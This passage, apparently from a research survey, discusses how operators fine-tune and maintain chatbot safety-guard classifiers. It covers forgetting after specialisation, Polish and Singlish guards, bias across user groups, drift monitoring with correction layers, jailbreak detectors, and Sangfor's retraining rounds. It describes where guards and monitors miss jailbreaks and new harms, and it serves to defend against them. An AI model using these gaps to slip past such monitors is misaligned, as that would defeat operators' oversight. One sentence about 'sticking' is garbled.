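### What a guard loses when it specialises

Training on one chatbot can also make a guard worse at things it could do before. Martin and Roger describe two such failures.

In the first, which they call overflowing, a model trained to detect whether a conversation involves a cyberattack also flagged chemical weapons and misinformation, although its instructions mentioned only cyberattacks. It had learned a broader rule than its instructions described. This might be welcome in a general safety classifier, but if an operator sends different kinds of harm to different reviewers, some conversations would go to the wrong ones.

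The second, sticking, is more serious for guards that take a written policy as input. After training on cyberattack conversations, the model was given similar conversations with a new question, whether the user was French. It kept answering "yes" for the harmful ones, though it had answered correctly before the training. If an operator fine-tunes such a guard on its own traffic, later edits to the policy may have little effect because the guard no longer uses the text. Sticking appeared when the new conversations resembled the training ones, as an operator's will.

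Fine-tuning can cause worse damage than ignored instructions. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless instruction examples, and all three became worse at refusing harmful requests, to very different degrees. A random sample of live traffic is also mostly harmless, so an operator who fine-tunes on one should check that the guard still catches harms missing from the sample.

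The usual remedy is to mix old data back into the training. In Martin and Roger's experiments, further training on general instructions largely removed both overflowing and sticking, and only slightly lowered accuracy on the original task.

Much of the benefit of the classification training disappeared when Martin and Roger shuffled the classification and instruction examples together. A classification example teaches the model one token, the "1" or "0", while an instruction example in their data had about 4,000. With 3,000 classification examples and 200,000 instruction examples, only about one token in 270,000 came from classification. The benefit survived when they did all the classification training first and the instruction training afterwards, or when they gave the classification examples more weight. This is less of a problem for an operator that mixes its own labels with a guard's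 original training data, since both kinds of example usually end in a short verdict, but a hundred thousand old labels can still outweigh a few thousand local ones.

If the old examples follow a different policy from the operator's, they will also pull the guard towards that policy. It seems safest to keep old examples mainly for harms that are missing from the local sample. These will usually be rare harms such as self-harm, since a few thousand random conversations may contain only a handful of cases.

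Forgetting matters less to a company with several chatbots if it uses low-rank add-ons, because these leave the original guard unchanged. The company can train and load a separate add-on for each chatbot, and use the original guard for a new chatbot until it has labelled data.

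## Do the gains hold for other languages and user groups, and as traffic changes?

The ToxicChat results come from a narrow group of users. Lin and colleagues sampled prompts from anonymous visitors to one research demo over two weeks in 2023, and more than 99% of the prompts are in English. They acknowledge that traffic from busier services such as ChatGPT would better reflect users' demographics and languages, but they had no access to it.

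Because the demo was anonymous, ToxicChat has no record of users' age, gender, ethnicity, country or health. Researchers therefore can't use it to test whether a classifier wrongly flags teenagers more often than adults, or misses more abuse in one dialect than in another. They could guess some of these traits from the text, but the test half has only 362 toxic prompts, so most groups would have too few to measure recall.

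### Polish prompts and Polish posts

*Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes how its team built Sójka, the Polish classifier that Baszta's developers chose as a rival. More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 Polish texts, a mix of chatbot prompts and social media posts. Each text received seven or eight ratings on average, and the model learned to predict the share of raters who put a text in each category of harm.

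They then ran Sójka and several other guards on 3,000 random prompts from Polish chatbot users. The version of Sójka in this test had trained on 6,285 of the labelled texts. These counts follow from the published rates:

| Guard | Parameters | Flagged | Correct | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sójka | 124 million | 85 | 66 | 19 | 77.7% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 124 million | 206 | 65 | 141 | 31.6% |
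| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 323 | 44 | 279 | 13.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 581 | 66 | 515 | 11.4% |

Sójka made about as many correct flags as the best of the other guards, with far fewer false alarms. Llama Guard was at a particular disadvantage because Polish is not among the eight languages that *PL-Guard* (2025) lists it as supporting.

The guards' results in the table are only loosely comparable, because annotators judged each guard's flags under that guard's own policy and every guard used its default threshold. Sójka's policy has five categories and leaves out jailbreaks, while Llama Guard's has 14. Annotators read only the prompts that at least one guard had flagged, so the true recall of every guard is unknown. They also judged all the flagged prompts under Sójka's policy, so Wróbel and colleagues could have reported how many of the harmful ones Sójka caught, but they did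 not.

HerBERT-PL-Guard, trained partly on machine-translated data, does much better on a translated test. Górski and colleagues ran it on Polish translations of WildGuard's test prompts, where its F1 was 0.816 and it wrongly flagged 7.0% of harmless prompts. Sójka's F1 was 0.475. Much of the reversal comes from the difference in how common harmful prompts are. About 44% of the translated prompts are harmful, so a 7% false alarm rate lowers F1 only slightly. Among 3,000 real prompts with about 66 harmful ones, the same rate would produce about 205 false alarms.

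Górski and colleagues also compared Sójka with their own model, Baszta, on four public Polish test sets. They fitted both models' thresholds to the same validation data. Each percentage is the share of harmless texts that a model wrongly flagged.

| Test set | Baszta F1 | Sójka F1 | Baszta false alarms | Sójka false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from the website Wykop | 0.667 | 0.754 | 85.5% | 23.0% |
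| Cyberbullying posts | 0.671 | 0.438 | 10.2% | 8.7% |
| Translated chatbot prompts | 0.562 | 0.475 | 35.7% | 19.7% |
| Hand-written hate speech cases | 0.644 | 0.767 | 33.4% | 66.1% |

The task on the Wykop posts is to predict whether moderators removed a post. Sójka did better on both measures, which Górski and colleagues attribute to its training on Polish social media that volunteers had labelled. A classifier that flagged everything would match Baszta's F1 of 0.667 if half the posts were harmful.

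Baszta had about four times as much training text as Sójka, including Sójka's own dataset, so a shortage of Polish examples can't explain its loss. The extra data came from sources with different labelling rules, and much of it taught the model to detect offensive language instead of predicting moderators' decisions. The two classifiers also have different base models. Training data could also explain Baszta's lead on cyberbullying, because it trained on posts from the collection that supplied that test. Górski and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but near-copies may remain.

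### Local English in Singapore

Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, mixes in words from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. *LionGuard* (2024) gives the example of a comment calling people "CECA dogs". CECA is a trade agreement between Singapore and India whose name has become an insult for Indian immigrants. The locally trained LionGuard classifier flagged the comment as hateful, while OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective API and Llama Guard did not. LionGuard missed other examples that the general tools caught, including one that called immigrants "leeches".

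*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that low-rank fine-tuning on about 31,000 Singlish sentences raised Llama Guard 3 8B's F1 on a Singlish safety benchmark from 55.2 to 89.8. That recovers 77% of the loss if a perfect score is attainable. Some of the gain came from learning the policy, because the training data and the benchmark share a Singaporean list of harms.

The finished product uses a much smaller classifier that reads embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) from an OpenAI model. In the pilot, it scored 85.8 on the same benchmark and took a minute to train on an ordinary processor, compared with 16 hours on a data-centre GPU for Llama Guard. The final version was trained on 26,207 texts, of which 20,333 were comments from local forums. Training on local comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for public English data alone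 and 81.5 for both. If the English-only version was trained on just the 3,776 public texts in the final mixture, its smaller training set explains some of the gap between it and the local-only version.

These results do not come from chatbot traffic, although the final mixture included 2,098 chatbot requests that a language model made by rewriting local comments. Three language models labelled the training texts. Tan and colleagues chose these models from six candidates for their agreement with six human annotators, and discarded texts on which the models disagreed. An operator could use this method to avoid labelling tens of thousands of texts by hand, but would still need some human labels to check the models.

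The local classifier outscored Llama Guard 4 on the Singlish part of the benchmark, 88.1 to 60.6, but scored lower on the Tamil part, 66.6 to 73.0. Adding machine-translated training data didn't help. A version trained only on Singlish scored 50.9 in Tamil, and adding Malay and Tamil translations of the same data lowered that to 23.1. After a manual review, Tan and colleagues suspect that some translations lost the toxicity of the original comments or got their context wrong.

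### Translated and real data in 17 languages

Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, relied on translation on a much larger scale. Their guard covers 17 languages and learned from 1.47 million translated examples and 430,000 real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. GPT-4o labelled the real ones. They also trained versions on each part alone. The results for the version built on Qwen2.5 7B are:

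| Training data | F1 on PolyGuard's translated test | F1 on multilingual benchmarks | Recall on other unsafe texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.8 |
| Real | 64.7 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| Both | 83.8 | 74.9 | 81.3 |

The translated examples made a large difference only on the test translated from the same source. On the other benchmarks, the real conversations did as well or better with less than a third as many examples. But each score comes from a single run, and the last column cannot show false alarms because every text in it is unsafe.

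Removing the real conversations hurt performance on ToxicChat the most, as it did for WildGuard. But ToxicChat is almost entirely English, and Kumar and colleagues used Google Translate to make the multilingual version of OpenAI's evaluation set. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence of how much a set of real Polish or Thai conversations would help on Polish or Thai traffic. The Polish comparison of 3,000 prompts is more relevant, but it compares finished products instead of one model before and after training.

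### Differences between groups of users

Singlish is a variety of English, so the results from Singapore also suggest that a guard can do badly on a dialect of a language it supports. But F1 combines misses and false alarms, so the scores don't show whether guards block harmless messages from Singlish speakers more often.

The hand-written Polish cases come from HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech detectors, not from chatbot traffic. Baszta's hate category wrongly flagged 43% of the positive statements about identity groups among them. At the same thresholds, it wrongly flagged 5.5% of ordinary safe text. OpenAI's early model had a similar fault with the phrase "black women".

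These errors occur on messages that mention a group, whoever wrote them. They probably affect members of the group more than other users, since people often mention their own religion, ethnicity or sexuality when asking for advice. Measuring that would require knowing which users belong to the group.

Converting annotators' votes into labels can also disadvantage a minority. When Wróbel and colleagues tested Sójka, they counted a text as hateful only if at least 60% of raters had called it that. If a third of the raters recognised an insult aimed at their own community and nobody else did, the text would count as harmless. Training on the share of votes preserves some of their judgement, but an operator has to set a lower threshold to act on it.

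An operator with a chatbot for schools or patients can measure a gap between groups without collecting details about individuals, because the service a person uses shows which group they belong to. Suppose its guard wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages from adults and 4% from pupils. With about 1,100 harmless conversations from each group, a standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a fall in recall from 80% to 70% would take much more labelling, because the test would need about 290 harmful conversations per group, or roughly 4,100 random ones at ToxicChat's prevalence.

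The consequences of an error also differ between groups. Wróbel and colleagues intend Sójka's self-harm flag to trigger an offer of help, such as a crisis line, instead of a block. They also warn that it may do worse on medical text, which its training data covers poorly.

### Changes in traffic and changes in policy

A classifier that works well for its current users can become outdated in two ways. In input drift, people start writing different things, such as new slang or new jailbreaks, while the rules stay the same. In policy drift, the operator changes what counts as harmful. If x is a message and y is its correct label, input drift changes P(x) and policy drift changes P(y | x).

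After input drift, the operator only needs to label new examples, because the old labels are still correct. Policy drift makes some old labels wrong, and continuing to train on them teaches the classifier the old policy.

Piet and colleagues found that developers can sometimes handle input drift without new human labels. They compared the fixed jailbreak detector, which slowly lost accuracy, with one they retrained every week on its own predictions for that week's prompts. With false alarms limited to 0.1% of harmless prompts, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks and the fixed one caught 95.8%. Weekly retraining on correct labels also gave 99.7%, but it would have required people to label about 21,000 more prompts.

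Self-training worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so the detector recognised most new ones well enough to label them. Self-training would fail on a jailbreak that the detector classifies as harmless with high confidence, and it cannot adapt the detector to a new policy.

For unfamiliar jailbreaks, Piet and colleagues built a second detector that needs no training. It takes each prompt that produced a harmful reply, replaces the harmful request with ten others that the chatbot normally refuses, and counts the kinds of harm in the new replies. Five or more kinds suggest a general-purpose jailbreak. The second detector caught some attacks that the self-trained one missed, but it was less accurate overall, so they propose using it to flag new threats for human analysts.

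### Repairs with a few hundred labels

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, add a small correction layer to an existing guard and retrain that layer when the traffic changes. The layer uses the guard's internal activity to estimate the probability that its verdict is wrong under the operator's policy, and reverses the verdict if that probability exceeds 50%. It has separate linear probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts because a wrong "safe" verdict misses harm, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless.

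The tests covered three guards and two datasets, with GPT-5-Nano applying a written policy to provide the correct labels. Agreement with the policy rose in all six combinations of guard and dataset. The layer caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe texts that the guard had missed, but in three of the six combinations it also increased the share of safe texts blocked.

The correction layer can also handle a change of policy. Sandoval and Topcu added a rule that a chatbot breaks the policy by agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if its reply contains nothing harmful. On one dataset, two guards that had not been trained on this rule had about 12 points lower recall for it than for the rules they had been trained on. The correction layer reduced the gap to less than 2 points. Because a language model supplied the labels, an operator could rewrite the policy and have the model relabel the old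 examples.

The same layer monitors for drift without labels, using a cumulative sum. In its simplest form, this is

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is 1 if the layer's confidence in the guard's verdict on message t is unusually low, and 0 otherwise. The constant k is slightly above the usual share of such messages. In normal traffic the sum keeps falling back to zero, but a lasting increase in that share makes the sum climb until it passes a limit and triggers an alarm.

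To simulate drift, Sandoval and Topcu held back ten categories of harm and gradually mixed each into the traffic of Llama Guard 3, up to 30% of messages. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of traffic and about 420 of its messages had arrived. Since all toxic prompts together make up only 7.1% of ToxicChat, these runs don't show that the monitor would notice a new harm that stays rare. The monitor also raised an alarm in 14 of 90 runs without drift. A simpler monitor, which watched for changes in the distribution of the guard's scores, detected the drift in all 100 runs slightly later and had no false alarms.

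After an alarm, the operator labels 300 recent conversations, retrains the layer and tests it on another 300. The operator accepts the repair if recall and the share of safe texts blocked are each no more than 5 points worse than before the drift. If the repair fails, the operator can label 300 more conversations and try again, up to four attempts in total.

In a separate set of 100 simulated episodes, this method repaired 79, and 64 of those needed only the first batch. The median number of labels used was 600, the mean over all 100 episodes was 870, and the maximum was 1,500. When only the size of the dataset limited the number of labels, the method could repair 87 episodes. The other 13 failed even with 1,800 to 3,700 labels, so more labels alone would probably not have helped.

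Some of the successful repairs may have been unnecessary. The new layer had better recall than the old one in only 44 of the 79 cases, and the median improvement was 1.4 points. The test was also imprecise, because recall measured on 300 conversations had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, about as large as the permitted loss.

When a repair fails, the remaining option is to fine-tune the guard itself. Sandoval and Topcu did this for a disinformation episode in which 3,720 labels had brought no lasting improvement. Fine-tuning on 480 of those labels raised the guard's recall by 6.3 points, but in four of five runs the guard then blocked too many safe texts. After they retrained the correction layer on 300 fresh labels, this problem did not occur in any of the five runs. The layer had apparently failed earlier because the guard's internal activity lacked the information it needed, and fine-tuning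 changed that activity.

Repeated drift was harder to handle. In five deployments that faced one new category after another, the method completed between zero and four repairs before it stopped. Three deployments ended when a repair failed, and two when a new category triggered no alarm. All the drift was artificial, and the method requires access to the guard's internals, which most commercial services do not offer.

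### Retraining in rounds at Sangfor

Sangfor retrains its whole guard for each new threat. According to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, the company's staff confirm the problem and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then generate about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless, and other automatic steps check them.

The current guard classifies each example eight times. The system keeps every example that the guard gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some of the easy ones, and trains a new model on these and the data from earlier rounds. It releases the new model if F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on each earlier threat.

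On gambling requests, for example, F1 rose from 52.4 for the original guard to 98.6 after the round that targeted them, and was still 98.2 two rounds later. Keeping the old data in the mixture seems to have prevented the forgetting that fine-tuning can cause.

A round of the automated process takes 16 to 24 hours, including about 2 hours of human work. Sangfor's manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat, in elapsed time, not staff hours. The company says the automated process takes roughly a fifth as long, but the ratio is closer to a third when comparing the midpoints of the two ranges.

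Sangfor faced 15 new threats in about two months of 2026, and the system handled 14. It failed twice on an attack in a low-resource language, because the models that generate its training data are weak in such languages. Translation caused similar problems for Tamil in Singapore. Operators whose users write in these languages may need more human labels for each update.

A rival system that adapts only to unusual-looking inputs had an F1 of 18.8 on misinformation about territorial sovereignty, because those messages looked like ordinary traffic and did not trigger any adaptation. Sangfor learns of many such gaps from customers' complaints.

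### A yearly labelling budget

If a classifier loses d points of recall per month, the operator tolerates a loss of t points, and each repair takes L labels, then

labels per year = 12 · d · L / t

Piet and colleagues found that the share of jailbreaks missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months, or about 0.6 points a month. At that rate, with the 5-point tolerance and average of 870 labels per episode from Sandoval and Topcu's experiment, an operator would need a repair about every eight and a half months and a little over 1,200 labels a year. If recall fell five times as fast, the operator would need seven repairs and about 6,200 labels a year. These estimates combine figures from different systems and simulated traffic, so they are illustrative and not a forecast.

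Measuring the decline can take more labels than repairing the classifier. At ToxicChat's prevalence, measuring recall to within 4 points takes about 5,100 random labels, and doing so every quarter would take more than 20,000 a year. An operator with a small budget could instead repair the classifier on a fixed schedule or after an alarm, and save full measurements for major changes to the chatbot or its policy.

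The formula also assumes a steady decline, but new threats can arrive suddenly. Sangfor's pace would amount to about 90 new threats a year. Covering them would require about 78,000 labels at 870 per threat, or at least 2,700 confirmed examples and about 180 hours of human work with Sangfor's automated process.
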